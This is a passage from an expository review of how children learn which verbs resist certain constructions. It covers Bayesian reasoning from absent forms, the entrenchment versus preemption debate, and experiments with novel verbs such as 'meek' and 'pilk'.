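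In their view, the real obstacle is computation. A child may have heard enough to single out the right grammar and still be unable to find it, because the number of candidates grows far too fast for the child to search them all. Kearns and Valiant showed in 1994 that learning even simple automata can be as hard as breaking a code. Their result depends on unproved but widely held assumptions about which problems are hard. It holds even when someone labels every example as good or bad, so the difficulty would remain even if parents corrected every error.

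Clark and Lappin use the same results against some theories of innate grammar. Linguists have often proposed that children are born with a finite set of possible grammars and only have to choose one by setting switches, or "parameters". But the proofs of hardness use finite sets of this kind, and a finite set can still be far too large to search. The proposal therefore needs a workable method of choosing, and Clark and Lappin wrote in 2010 that nobody had supplied one.

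The obstacle can't be absolute, since children do learn languages. The proofs show that no efficient method works for every grammar in a class, but the grammars of human languages may be among the easy cases. Clark and Lappin think grammars are easier to learn when their categories correspond to patterns that a learner can observe, such as which words can fill the same gap in a sentence. In 2007, Alexander Clark and Rémi Eyraud described an efficient learner that uses such patterns. It assumes that if two expressions can fill one of the same gaps, they can fill all the same gaps.

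That assumption leads to the errors in Baker's paradox. "Gave" and "donated" both fit in "She ___ a painting to the museum", so this learner would also accept "\*She donated the museum a painting". Clark and Lappin recognise that words are rarely fully interchangeable, and they describe later grammars whose categories can overlap. These grammars have encouraging mathematical properties, but nobody had yet shown that a learner could use them to acquire a whole human language. Clark and Lappin's case against the older argument is therefore stronger than their case for a particular alternative. The lack of corrections doesn't show that children need innate knowledge of grammar, but some kind of innate bias might still make the search manageable.

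### The size principle

A child deciding about a single verb can compare two hypotheses with a short calculation, without searching through all possible grammars.

Clark and Lappin give a simple example. Suppose a learner has heard three types of sentence. One hypothesis allows only those three, each equally likely, and the other allows two more. Under the first hypothesis, each sentence she hears had a probability of 1/3, and under the second, 1/5. For $n$ sentences, the ratio between the two is

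$$\frac{(1/3)^n}{(1/5)^n}=\left(\frac{5}{3}\right)^n.$$

The data favor the smaller hypothesis by a factor of 1.67 after one sentence and about 165 after ten. In general, when two hypotheses fit the data, the one that allows fewer possibilities gains support with every example, because it gave a higher probability to what the learner heard. This is called the size principle.

Real sentence types are not equally likely, so what counts is how much of the larger hypothesis's probability belongs to forms that never appear. Take "donate". Under the hypothesis "the verb alternates", a speaker who uses it to describe a gift chooses the double-object form ("donate the museum a painting") with probability $r$ and the prepositional form otherwise. Under "prepositional only", the speaker always chooses the prepositional form. If the child hears the verb $n$ times, always in the prepositional form, the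 first hypothesis gave this a probability of $(1-r)^n$ and the second gave it a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule, if she began with no preference between them, her confidence in "prepositional only" should now be

$$\frac{1}{1+(1-r)^n}.$$

| How often she would expect the missing form ($r$) | Confidence after 10 exposures | Exposures needed for 95% | Exposures needed for 95% if she began 90% sure that the verb alternates |
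|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 90.3% | 14 | 24 |
| 5% | 62.5% | 58 | 101 |
| 1% | 52.5% | 293 | 512 |

Chomsky's 1981 suggestion already depended on what the learner expects to hear, and the table shows how much that expectation matters. If the child expects the double-object form half the time, five exposures without it are enough. If she expects it one time in twenty, she needs 58, and after ten she can do little better than guess. For rare forms, the number she needs is roughly three divided by $r$. Her initial opinion about whether the verb alternates matters less. If she starts out 90% sure that it does, she needs less than twice as many exposures in every row. Hierarchical Bayesian learning deals with how she might get such an opinion from the other verbs she knows.

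In the calculation so far, hearing "donate the museum a painting" once would prove that the verb alternates, but people make mistakes. Suppose speakers produce the form by mistake once in every 1,000 uses of the verb. If $r$ is 50%, hearing it once multiplies the odds that the verb alternates by 500, and nine more prepositional uses cancel this. If $r$ is 5%, cancelling the effect of hearing it once takes 78. A learner who reasons this way can recover from other people's mistakes, but she recovers slowly when the form would be rare even if the verb alternated.

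### "Last" and "defenestrate"

The same arithmetic may explain why people treat unfamiliar verbs differently from common ones. Most English speakers have heard "last" thousands of times but never in the passive, and they reject "\*An hour was lasted by the meeting". They may have come across "defenestrate", to throw somebody out of a window, only three times, perhaps always in the active, yet they readily accept "The minister was defenestrated by the rebels".

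Suppose a learner is initially 50% confident that a verb has no passive, and expects verbs that do have one to be passive only 1% of the time. After she hears 1,000 active uses of "last" and no passive ones, the odds are about 23,000 to 1 that it has no passive. Three active uses of "defenestrate" raise her confidence that it has no passive only to 50.8%. Verbs with similar meanings, such as "throw" and "eject", do have passives, so she has good reason to assume that "defenestrate" does too.

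The pair is only an illustration, because the verbs also differ in meaning. Throwing a minister through a window affects him, but a meeting that lasts an hour doesn't affect the hour, and speakers might object to "lasted" for that reason without having counted anything. Counting each verb separately also can't be the whole explanation, because adults reject "\*The funny clown chuckled Lisa" even though they hear "chuckle" much less often than "laugh".

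### Infinitely many good sentences are missing too

Children never hear most grammatical sentences, but a sentence's absence counts against it only to the extent that they would probably have heard it if it were grammatical. Suppose a particular twenty-word sentence, if grammatical, has one chance in a trillion of being the next thing somebody says. After 4.28 million sentences without it, the odds that the language excludes it have risen by about four parts in a million. The absence of any one sentence with "donate" is similarly weak evidence. But the child can consider the double-object pattern as a whole. Sentences such as "Donate the museum a painting" and "Donate the school some books" are each very improbable, but together they may make up a noticeable share of what people would say with the verb if the pattern were allowed.

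The learner also can't reject every sentence whose probability falls below some cut-off, as Clark and Lappin explain. Children hear some ungrammatical sentences, so at least one of these has a probability above zero. But if a language has infinitely many sentences, infinitely many of them must be less probable than that one, because all the probabilities add up to one. Some long grammatical sentences are therefore rarer than common mistakes. A low frequency alone doesn't show that a form is ungrammatical, so the learner has to compare how often she hears it with how often she should expect to.

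A more troublesome version of the objection concerns the hypothesis that the language consists of exactly the sentences the learner has heard. No other hypothesis excludes as much, so the size principle favours this one over every real grammar. Like most statisticians, Clark and Lappin answer that a more complicated hypothesis is justified only if it explains the data better. A list of four million sentences is an extremely long description of English, whereas a much shorter grammar covers the same sentences.

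The child can apply this test to single exceptions as well. Suppose it takes ten bits to note in her grammar that "donate" has no double-object form. In Chater and Vitányi's framework, this is like starting with odds of about 1,000 to 1 against the exception. If she expects the missing form half the time, the note shortens the description of each prepositional use by one bit, so after ten uses it has saved as many bits as it took to add. If she expects the form 5% of the time, this takes 136 uses. A learner like this will record exceptions for common verbs and apply the general rule to rare ones.

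If she draws 1,000 conclusions with exactly 95% confidence in each, about 50 will probably be mistaken, and she will avoid some acceptable forms. But hearing people use those forms can correct her. Baker called this kind of error benign.

### Speech is not a random sample

The calculations treat each exposure as an independent random draw. In real speech, people say "good morning" and "good night" at different times of day, and answers depend on questions. Clark and Lappin accept that the assumption is false but defend it as an approximation. They argue that the learner only needs the frequency of each form to stabilize over a large amount of speech, and that local connections between sentences matter less as the sample grows.

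Chater and Vitányi are less confident that frequencies settle at any scale, because an academic journal, for example, has connections between sentences, paragraphs, sections and even articles. Their own theorem doesn't require frequencies to settle, which is its main advantage over Horning's.

For a child with a limited number of exposures, connected speech makes absence weaker evidence than the table implies. Suppose she hears "donate" 58 times, but in only six conversations about charity, and each speaker sticks to whichever form came up first. She then has closer to six independent observations than 58. At an expected rate of 5%, her confidence should be about 58%, not 95%. The absence of a form still counts against it, but she needs much longer to become confident.

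A harder problem is that a form may be missing either because the language excludes it or because nobody had reason to use it. If adults talk about making people sing as seldom as Bowerman's daughters did, a child could hear "sing" thousands of times and learn very little about whether "sing someone" can mean "make someone sing". The rate $r$ should reflect how often speakers have reason to use the form, which can't be determined from the verb's frequency alone.

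## Which absences would a learner count?

"The baby laughed" has no direct object, but if nobody made the baby laugh, the sentence is poor evidence that "Mom laughed the baby" is ungrammatical. A learner who treats absence as evidence therefore has to decide which sentences to count.

Under the entrenchment hypothesis, a learner counts every absence. The more often she hears "laugh" in any attested use, the less acceptable she finds its unattested uses. Under the preemption hypothesis, she counts an absence only when a speaker uses another form to express the same meaning. For example, "Mom made the baby laugh" is evidence against "Mom laughed the baby" because the speaker chose it where the shorter form would have expressed the same meaning.

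### Counting every use

The psychologists Martin Braine and Patricia Brooks proposed in 1995 that entrenchment limits overgeneralisation. Boyd and Goldberg explain in *Learning What NOT to Say* (2011) that, on this account, learning one pattern for a verb tends to block the verb's use in others. The child needn't notice that anything is missing. Repetition alone could make "the baby laughed" so familiar that other uses of "laugh" sound odd.

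In 2008 the linguist Anatol Stefanowitsch turned entrenchment into an inference from absence. His learner works out how often a verb would appear in a construction if verbs and constructions combined freely, and compares that number with what she has heard. The expected count is

$$E=\frac{f(\text{verb})\times f(\text{construction})}{N},$$

where $f$ is a frequency and $N$ is the total number of verbs in the corpus, the collection of language under study. His corpus contained 136,551 verbs. "Say" occurred 3,333 times and the double-object construction 1,824 times, so "say" should have turned up in that construction about 44.5 times, in sentences like "\*Dad said Sue something nice". It never did. If verbs fell into constructions at random, the chance of that would be less than one in a billion billion. A verb with only 30 uses has an expected count of 0.4, and a learner would miss it about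 two times in three even if the form were allowed. She would need about 225 uses before total absence became as unlikely as one in twenty.

Boyd and Goldberg object that such a learner would reject acceptable sentences. "Swim" and "cough" are common verbs that rarely take an object, yet a children's book has a dinosaur who "swam his friends to the mainland", and a website describes a python that "coughed her back out". The learner would also fail to reject some unacceptable sentences, because a rare verb in a rare construction has an expected count near zero, so she could learn nothing from its absence.

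How much the dinosaur example weakens the account depends on how the learner classifies sentences. If she groups "swam his friends to the mainland" with all other sentences that have a direct object, she should have expected to hear many such sentences with "swim". If she groups it under a narrower pattern, in which somebody moves something along a path, she should have expected far fewer, and their absence is weaker evidence that the sentence is ungrammatical. Stefanowitsch's formula takes the list of constructions as given, but a child has to arrive at one.

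### Counting only competitors

Preemption began as an explanation of how people learn words. A child who says "goed" hears "went" every time she might have expected "goed". According to Eve Clark's 1987 principle of contrast, both words can be English only if they differ in meaning. The child finds no difference, and adults always say "went", so she gives up "goed". Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues (2015), in *Preemption versus Entrenchment*, describe the child's coinage "unappear" as being replaced by "disappear" in the same way.

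Whole sentences are harder, because two constructions seldom mean exactly the same thing. English speakers use both "give her the book" and "give the book to her", and contrast gives the child no reason to drop either. In an example from Boyd and Goldberg, a child says, "I gave the dog my sandwich", and an adult answers, "You gave your sandwich to the dog!?" The adult has changed the construction to stress who got the sandwich, not to correct the child. For this reason, Pinker and Bowerman both doubted that preemption could explain the restrictions on verbs.

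Adele Goldberg, a linguist who has argued for preemption between constructions since 1995, answered that learners take the context into account. Her favourite verb is "explain", whose misuse gave her 2019 book its title, *Explain Me This*. Suppose people have been talking about Zach, and the new information is the answer to his question. Speakers would normally favour the double-object form here, as in "She told him the answer". If a learner keeps hearing "She explained the answer to him" in such situations, she can infer that "\*She explained him the answer" is not available. A single instance proves little, since the speaker may have had some subtle reason for the longer form or may have misspoken. In *Corpus evidence of the viability of statistical preemption* (2011), Goldberg expresses the idea as a probability:

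$$P(\text{competing construction}\mid\text{context suited to the missing construction, and this verb}).$$

This is high for "explain" and low for "tell". The strength of preemption also depends on $\ln F$, where $F$ is the number of times the learner has heard the verb in the competing construction in suitable contexts. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 hearings to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

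A parent's reformulation fits this description too, and Boyd and Goldberg treat it as a special case of preemption. But a child who has said nothing can also learn from hearing a competing form, provided she expected the other one.

Stefanowitsch doubted that speech contains the evidence preemption requires. "Explain" has only the prepositional form, so speakers must use that form even in situations that would suit the double-object form. "Tell" has both, so speakers should use its prepositional form more selectively. In *Constructional Preemption by Contextual Mismatch* (2011), he reported no such difference in usage between verbs like "explain" and verbs like "tell". Goldberg replied that he hadn't examined the relevant probabilities, and she found that constructions were "somewhat less constrained" with verbs that don't alternate. A slight difference may be enough for a learner who hears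 many examples, but each example would be less informative than the comparison of "went" with "goed" suggests.

### One verb, counted both ways

Counts that Amy Bidgood and colleagues published in 2021 make it possible to treat "laugh" by either method. They searched the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words, for 120 verbs. If periphrastic causatives such as "made the girl laugh" are left aside, the 120 verbs occurred about 1.6 million times, including about 467,000 times with a direct object. "Laugh" occurred 8,146 times. By Stefanowitsch's formula, it should have had a direct object about

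$$\frac{8{,}146\times 466{,}936}{1{,}596{,}681}\approx 2{,}382$$

times. It had one 31 times.

Most of those 8,146 sentences are irrelevant to preemption, which depends on how often speakers choose "made the girl laugh" over "laughed the girl". For "laugh", the corpus has 101 periphrastic causatives and 31 sentences of the transitive type, so the periphrastic share is 77%. That share is about 2% for "boil" and about 0.1% for the other verbs taken together.

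That 77% is only a stand-in for Goldberg's probability, because a corpus doesn't mark which contexts would have suited the missing form. Robenalt and Goldberg (2015), in *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption*, point out that "She made him cry" competes with "\*She cried him" only if she caused the crying directly. If she caused it indirectly, a speaker would need "made" anyway. They didn't try to separate the two kinds of sentence, which would have meant coding tens of thousands by hand.

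Competitors are also rare. In the speech to children that Ambridge and colleagues examined for their 2015 study, periphrastic causatives made up 0.4% of verb uses and passives 2.2%, and they doubted that children hear enough of either. Wang and colleagues used about 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. In those conversations, 99 of the 1,781 uses of "laugh" as a verb are periphrastic causatives, as are 15 of the 724 uses of "smile" as a verb.

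Even a few sentences are enough if the learner strongly expected the missing form in each. In the Bayesian calculation, each sentence without the form adds $-\ln(1-r)$ to the log odds against its being grammatical, where $r$ is how likely the form would have been on that occasion if it were grammatical. Suppose the learner gave "laughed the baby" a 50% chance in each of the 99 causal sentences and a 0.1% chance in each of the other 1,682. The 99 would contribute 68.6 and the rest 1.7, so nearly all her evidence would come from the competitor. If she had given the form a 5% chance in the other sentences, they would contribute 86 and outweigh the 99. For such a learner, entrenchment and preemption are more like different assumptions about $r$ than rival mechanisms. Under entrenchment, $r$ is the same for every use of the verb, while under preemption it is zero unless the speaker had a reason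 to use the missing form.

### Judging familiar verbs

Other things being equal, common words make a sentence sound better, so people should prefer "The girl liked flowers" to "The maiden adored petunias". The preference is reversed for overgeneralisations, in which a verb is used in a construction it doesn't normally take. In 2004 the psychologist Anna Theakston asked five-year-olds, eight-year-olds and adults to judge 12 pairs of sentences, each pairing a common verb with a rarer one in a construction that neither normally takes. At all ages, people tended to find the rarer verb more acceptable, preferring "I dripped the carpet with juice" to "I spilled the carpet with juice". Brooks and colleagues had found a similar pattern in children's speech in 1999, when children between three and eight were more likely to say that someone "vanished" something than that someone "disappeared" it.

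Entrenchment predicts this, since people have heard "spill" more often than "drip". But preemption predicts it too, since people have presumably also heard "spill juice on the carpet" more often than "drip juice on the carpet". Every preempting sentence contains the verb, so it also entrenches it.

Robenalt and Goldberg looked for sentences for which the accounts predict different results. If preemption is what matters, a verb's frequency should make no difference when the odd sentence has no obvious competitor. They wrote novel sentences for 14 pairs of verbs and asked people to reword any that could be put better. The more common verb in a pair was on average almost 16 times as frequent as the other. For "The magician disappeared the rabbit", 18 out of 20 people gave the same rewording, "The magician made the rabbit disappear". People agreed little on how to reword sentences like "The lifeguard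 swam the children to shore". Robenalt and Goldberg therefore classed half the pairs as having a competitor and half as having none.

Another 108 people then rated the sentences from 1 to 5. When the novel sentence had a competitor, the rarer verb had an advantage of 0.45 points, measured against ordinary sentences with the same verbs. When it had none, the difference was 0.003 points. When Robenalt and Goldberg compared the novel sentences directly, without ordinary ones as a baseline, the advantage for rarer verbs with a competitor shrank to 0.28 points and fell just short of statistical significance, but the contrast between the two sets remained.

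In this experiment, most of the sentences without a competitor described somebody causing motion, a pattern English speakers extend freely. The sentences with a competitor used a mixture of constructions. Robenalt and Goldberg therefore ran a second experiment in which all 20 pairs described caused motion. Frequency again mattered only when people agreed on a better wording.

The second experiment supports preemption, but its two sets of sentences still differ in more than whether they have a competitor. Sentences with a competitor were like "The chef coated ranch dressing over the salad", with verbs that normally take the surface or container as their object. Sentences without one were like "The lion roared the veterinarian out of the enclosure", where the verb describes a noise or an expression and does not specify what ends up where. Also, the evidence against entrenchment is a failure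 to find an effect, first in seven pairs of verbs and then in ten.

A study by Ambridge and colleagues, published the same month, suggests the opposite. They tested 72 people in each of three groups, aged five to six, nine to ten and about nineteen. The children used a scale of five faces, from sad to happy, to rate sentences spoken by a toy dog that was supposedly learning English. The errors in the sentences came from four alternations (causative, dative, locative and passive) and involved 32 verbs that don't alternate. The researchers used 200 million words of British television subtitles to measure how often each verb occurred overall and how often it occurred in the closest competing construction.

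| Age group | Effect of total frequency (entrenchment) | Effect of competitor's frequency (preemption) |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | None found | None found |
| 9–10 | −0.13 | None found |
| Adults | −0.16 | None found |

The numbers are the change in rating for each unit of log frequency. If the logarithms are natural, adults rated an error about 0.37 points lower when the verb was ten times as common, and nine-year-olds rated it about 0.3 points lower. The preemption result is weaker evidence than it looks, because counting every appearance of a competing form is quite different from measuring Goldberg's probability. A verb that is common in the prepositional dative can be just as common in the double-object form.

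### When two counts rise and fall together

Earlier studies from Ambridge's group had produced conflicting results. According to Robenalt and Goldberg, two from 2012 found that preemption explained nothing beyond entrenchment, while one from 2014, using a larger corpus, found the reverse. In *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization*, Ambridge, Barak and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed the data from five papers with seemingly contradictory results. They replaced raw frequencies with measures of bias, which compare how a verb divides its uses between constructions with how other verbs do. Entrenchment and preemption each nearly always predicted people's ratings of errors like "\*She poured the cup with water" when tested alone, but their effects could rarely be separated when they were tested together.

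The difficulty is that the two predictors are collinear, meaning they rise and fall together. Bidgood and colleagues had the same problem when they used the same kind of measure with 96 children aged five to six, 96 aged nine to ten and 24 adults. The correlation between the entrenchment and preemption measures ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the sentences. Each measure predicted the ratings of every age group when tested alone, but when both were in the analysis, at most one had a significant effect, and which one varied. At a correlation of 0.86, the measures share about 74% of their variation, and estimating the separate effect of either as precisely as if they were unrelated would take nearly four times as many verbs, about 460 instead of the study's 120.

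Even that might not be enough, because the counts are not equally reliable. The total for "laugh" is based on thousands of sentences, while the count of its competitor is based on about a hundred. If preemption were the true cause but the corpus gave a poor measure of it, total frequency could wrongly appear to be the cause. This might be why preemption did better with the larger corpus in 2014.

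Bidgood and colleagues also tried to measure what children say. An experimenter described cartoons using one construction to encourage 64 five- and six-year-olds to use it with verbs that do not normally take it, as in "Bart laughed the girl". This was so effective that 23 of the children used every such verb wrongly, which left little variation between verbs to explain. Only preemption predicted which verbs attracted these transitive errors, and that effect disappeared when entrenchment was added to the analysis.

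Data from other languages haven't helped to separate entrenchment from preemption. *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure* (2020) reports how children and adults rated causative sentences in English, Japanese, Hindi, Hebrew and K'iche'. In the first four languages, entrenchment or preemption predicted the ratings, but the researchers couldn't tell which. In K'iche', for which they had only a small corpus, preemption effects appeared sporadically.

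The prefix "un-" offers the clearest way to separate entrenchment from preemption. English speakers say "untie" but not "\*unsqueeze". Every use of "squeeze" could entrench the verb without the prefix, but the competitor that could preempt "\*unsqueeze" is a different word, "release", so hearing it doesn't add to the count for "squeeze". In 2018, Ambridge and colleagues found separate effects of entrenchment and preemption in two earlier studies of such words and a new one with adults. Their meta-analysis across constructions also found both effects reliable, with preemption apparently growing stronger with age, though older children may just be better at rating sentences. The findings for "unsqueeze" also need not hold for "laughed the baby", where the competitor is a whole construction.

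### Counts and causes

Even if the correlation problem disappeared and preemption were clearly the better predictor, it wouldn't follow that anyone had learned from the competing form. The people whose sentences make up the corpus already knew that "laugh" resists an object, which is one reason they said "made her laugh" so often. The restriction could therefore have produced the count, rather than being learned from it.

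Meaning could also explain both how often one form is used and how people rate the alternative. Bidgood and colleagues had 20 adults watch cartoons of one character causing something to happen to another, and judge how far the cause and its result merged into a single event. These judgements predicted the acceptability of sentences at every age, even with entrenchment and preemption in the analysis. Laughing is something the baby does herself, a moment after whatever amused her. Adults may prefer "made her laugh" to "laughed her" for that reason. The frequency of the first would then predict the rating of the second even if no learner had counted anything. The analysis adjusts for meaning, but a single scale can't capture all of it.

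Wang and colleagues add that the corpora do not record the language that the raters themselves had encountered. Nobody has a record of everything a six-year-old has heard, so the studies use newspapers, novels, subtitles and other people's conversations instead. They therefore assign the same frequency for "giggle" to a child who has heard it twice and one who has heard it 500 times.

A frequency effect also can't show that people draw conclusions from absence. Braine and Brooks supposed that common verbs resist new uses because repetition has strengthened the old ones, which would produce much the same ratings as people comparing expected counts with actual ones. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to control what the learner hears. *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* reports the result stated in its title from experiments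 that did this with invented languages.

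## Do children and adults hold back with a new verb?

In an example from *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?*, adults who learn that the invented verb "tam" means laughing in a particular way reject "\*The funny clown tammed Lisa". Ambridge, Pine and colleagues (2012) point out in *The roles of verb semantics, entrenchment, and morphophonology* that children reject such sentences too. Neither group has been corrected for misusing "tam" or has long experience of hearing it without an object, so these can't be the reasons they reject the sentences.

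A novel verb also avoids the main weakness of the corpus studies, because the experimenter knows every sentence in which the learner has heard it. One group of children can hear the verb with a competing form and another group without it. If the groups then use the verb differently, the competing form is the likely cause. But children hear a novel verb for only a session or two, whereas they hear "laugh" for years. The method therefore suits preemption, which might work after a few sentences, better than entrenchment, which is supposed to build up over hundreds.

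### Before the errors begin

Experimenters can tell that a child is avoiding a construction with a new verb only if she would otherwise have used it, and two-year-olds often wouldn't. Olguin and Tomasello (1993) found that children of this age used a novel verb only in the construction in which they had heard it. According to Abbot-Smith and colleagues (2001), children gradually become more willing to use novel verbs in new constructions between two and three, but most remain conservative until just before their third birthday. This caution doesn't extend to nouns. Childers and Tomasello (2001) note that two-year-olds who learn a novel noun immediately use it in all kinds of sentences. Preschoolers are less cautious with verbs, and Perek and Goldberg (2017) report that after hearing only "It meeked" they readily say "She meeked it".

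Tomasello (2006), in *Construction Grammar For Kids*, proposes that toddlers are cautious with new verbs because their grammar consists of patterns tied to particular words, such as "X hit Y", so they have no general pattern to extend. A child like this couldn't use indirect negative evidence about "laugh", because nothing would lead her to expect an object after it.

Comprehension experiments suggest that toddlers know more than their speech shows. In a 1990 experiment by Naigles, 25-month-olds who heard "Big Bird is kradding Cookie Monster" looked longer at a scene in which Big Bird did something to Cookie Monster than at one in which the two acted separately. The sentence "Big Bird and Cookie Monster are kradding" reversed the preference. Critics replied that the children could have succeeded with only a rough idea of what each type of sentence describes.

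### "It's getting meeked"

In *How Children Constrain Their Argument Structure Constructions*, Brooks and Tomasello (1999) tested preemption directly by teaching novel verbs to 96 children, 32 each at ages two and a half, four and a half, and six or seven. Each child learned two verbs, one used with an object and the other without. A child might hear "Ernie's meeking the car" and then be asked "What's happening with the car?" The question makes the car the topic, so an easy answer is "It's meeking", a use the child has never heard. English lets the object become the subject in this way with some verbs ("Ernie's rolling the car", "It's rolling") but not with others ("Ernie's hitting the car", "\*It's hitting").

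Half the children also heard each verb in another construction that could serve the same purpose. For "meek" this was a passive, which let them answer "It's getting meeked". From age four and a half, hearing the alternative made children less likely to extend the verb to the construction they hadn't heard. Each child had one verb with the kind of meaning that alternating verbs have and one without it. From the same age, children were more cautious about extending the one without it.

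The experimenters decided which children heard the alternative, so the restriction can't have produced the exposure, whereas it could have in the corpus studies. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a competing form changes what children say. It is less clear that the children concluded anything about "It's meeking". A child who has just heard "It's getting meeked" may answer with that sentence while still believing that "It's meeking" would be fine. To find out, researchers would have to ask her how "It's meeking" sounds, or test her again some days later, when the passive is no longer fresh in her mind.

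The lack of an effect at two and a half doesn't show that preemption starts late. Children of that age seldom extend novel verbs anyway, so a competing form had little to prevent. The passive was also a difficult competing form for them. It is rare in speech to children, and Brooks and Tomasello (1999), in *Young children learn to produce passives with nonce verbs*, could conclude only that some children use it productively with new verbs before they turn three. Each group had only 16 children of each age, enough to reliably detect a difference of about one standard deviation but not a smaller one. Brooks and Zizak (2002) reported further evidence for preemption.

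### Two verbs for one action

Studying entrenchment requires verbs that children have heard for months or years, so researchers have to give up some control. Brooks, Tomasello and colleagues (1999), in *Young children's overgeneralizations with fixed transitivity verbs*, tested 72 children, 24 each aged three, four to five, and eight. Puppets performed four actions, each of which matched two English verbs of similar meaning, one more familiar to young children than the other. Each verb normally occurs either only with an object or only without one, and the experimenters' questions encouraged the children to break that restriction. At every age, the children broke it more often with the less familiar verb.

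Both verbs described the same action, so differences in meaning are less of a concern here than when researchers compare "laugh" with "boil". But Tomasello himself later pointed out that the study did not directly measure how often children hear each verb. Preemption could also have contributed to the result, as in Theakston's later comparison of "spill" and "drip".

The familiarity effect appeared at three, whereas the competing form made a difference only from four and a half. This doesn't establish that entrenchment develops first, because the two experiments differed too much in the amount of exposure. The three-year-olds had been hearing the familiar verbs in everyday life, perhaps for a year or more, while the children in the other experiment had only just started hearing "meek".

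### Pilking a cup to Toby

The causative pattern has another disadvantage for these experiments. A child who hears "Ernie's meeking" can't tell from the sentence whether Ernie is doing something, as in "Ernie's hitting", or undergoing it, as in "Ernie's rolling". If she doesn't extend the verb, she may just be unsure what it means. Conwell and Demuth (2007), in *Early syntactic productivity*, chose the dative instead, because its two forms mean nearly the same thing and children hear both often.

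They built a conveyor belt and a catapult out of Lego, and invited three-year-olds to send a cup or a key to two toys called Toby and Petey. They called one machine's action "pilking" and the other's "gorping". After each turn the experimenter described the action to the child, for example "You pilked the cup to Toby!", and the child then described it to her caregiver.

In the first experiment, 16 children each heard both verbs in the same dative form. In the second, another 16 heard one verb in the prepositional form and the other in the double-object form. The table gives the number of dative sentences the children produced, calculated from the published averages and percentages.

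| What the child heard | Same form | Other form |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: both verbs prepositional | 105 | 0 |
| Experiment 1: both verbs double-object | 114 | 1 |
| Experiment 2: the prepositional verb | 82 | 8 (9%) |
| Experiment 2: the double-object verb | 47 | 51 (52%) |

The only exception in the first experiment came from a child who had forgotten a name and asked, "Who did I pilk it to again?"

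A learner who treats the absence of a form as evidence against it should, if anything, have been more cautious in the second experiment. In that experiment, the experimenter used the double-object form with one verb and never with the other, which is mild evidence that the other doesn't allow it. In the first experiment, half the children heard no double-object sentences with either verb, so they had no reason to single one out. Yet the children extended the verbs far more in the second experiment. Conwell and Demuth think the children in the first experiment may have kept to one form because of priming, the tendency to reuse a construction one has just heard, or because an adult who uses only one form seems to expect the same form in reply. In either case, the children could have kept to the form they heard without having learned any restriction.

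Priming doesn't explain why the children in the second experiment extended verbs mainly in one direction, since both forms were equally fresh in their minds. Conwell and Demuth consider several other causes. Adults use the most common dative verbs, such as "give", mostly in the double-object form, but they use more different verbs in the prepositional form. A child who counts verbs rather than sentences might therefore consider the prepositional form the safer guess. The machines may also have contributed, because the cup or key often landed near the toy instead of reaching it. Toby then didn't clearly possess the cup, so "I pilked Toby the cup" may not have seemed quite true.

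Errors like "Don't say me that" occur when a speaker extends a verb from the prepositional form to the double-object form, which is the rarer direction. Only 7 of the 16 children did this with the new verb, mostly just once, whereas 13 extended it from the double-object form to the prepositional.

By the end of a session, the children had heard each verb about ten times, always in the same form. In the Bayesian calculation for "donate", a learner who expects the missing form half the time is 99.9% confident after ten exposures that the verb doesn't allow it. Yet these children used the double-object verb in the prepositional form about half the time. They may still have been using the evidence. One adult produced all the sentences during one game, so they provided far less evidence than ten independent observations would, and a child who recognized this would have had good reason to remain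 unsure whether the verb allowed the other form.

Conwell and Demuth excluded nine of the 25 children they tested in each experiment, mostly because the children didn't cooperate. There has been little follow-up. In *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, Misra and Kim (2024) name only two other studies of whether children extend a new verb to the other dative form, by Gropen and colleagues in 1989 and by Arunachalam in 2017. They cite both as evidence that learners often extend a dative verb to a form they haven't heard it in.

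### Too few uses of "donate" to count

Gropen and his colleagues also tested adults who had met a novel verb only in the prepositional form. Their willingness to use it in the double-object form depended on whether its meaning involved possession and on how many syllables it had. According to Misra and Kim, Coppock confirmed the effect of syllable count in 2009 but found no effect of whether a verb looked Germanic or Latin in origin.

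These clues may help with verbs that children hardly ever hear. Gropen and colleagues searched five collections of speech to children for dative verbs of Latin origin, the class that includes "donate", and found five uses, each of a different verb. That is too few for children to conclude anything from the absence of "donate the museum a painting". Conwell and Demuth infer that three-year-olds probably don't know that any verb is barred from the double-object form. Adults must have learned the restriction on "donate" later, either by hearing the verb more or by noticing that it is unlike "give" and "send".

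### Rating verbs nobody has heard

Children may avoid a sentence for many reasons other than thinking it wrong, so Ambridge, Pine and colleagues (2008) asked for judgements in *The effect of verb semantic class and verb frequency (entrenchment)*. Children aged five to six, children aged nine to ten, and adults rated sentences on a five-point scale. The verbs were all intransitive and came from three classes of meaning, each with a frequent verb, a rarer one and a novel one. One class, for example, had "laugh", "giggle" and an invented verb for a way of laughing. Participants rated each verb in a correct sentence without an object and an incorrect one with an object. The researchers measured how strongly people preferred the correct sentence, which allows for any general dislike of unfamiliar words.

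In all three age groups, this preference was strongest for the frequent verbs, weaker for the rarer ones and weakest for the novel ones. The verbs' meaning also mattered, and people objected most to the errors with verbs of laughing.

The order of the three kinds of verb fits the idea that people grow more confident about a restriction as they hear a verb more often. But uncertainty about what a new verb means could explain part of this order. People who are unsure of the meaning tend to give both sentences middling ratings, which would shrink the preference even if they had learned nothing from never hearing the verb used in a particular way. The comparison between "laugh" and "giggle" is less open to this problem, at least for adults, who know both words well. Like other comparisons of common and rarer verbs, though, it can't distinguish the effects of entrenchment from those of preemption.

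The effect of meaning is easier to isolate, because researchers can give two novel verbs the same exposure and vary only their meanings. Ambridge, Pine and Rowland (2011) did this in *Children use verb semantics to retreat from overgeneralization errors*, teaching adults and children of the same two age groups verbs whose meanings suggested either that they alternate or that they never take an object. The children used the meanings, so they could hold back with a verb they had barely heard, whether or not an innate constraint underlies the classes of meaning.

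The link with frequency extends beyond causatives. Ambridge and colleagues (2012) found that dative errors like "\*Marge pulled Homer the box" were less acceptable the more common the verb was. *The Retreat from Locative Overgeneralisation Errors* (Bidgood and colleagues, 2014) applied the novel-verb method to locatives. These studies partly replicate the earlier work, but overlapping teams ran them with much the same rating task. The youngest children's results are also inconsistent. They showed the frequency effect in 2008, but in the 2015 study by Ambridge and colleagues it appeared only from the age of nine.

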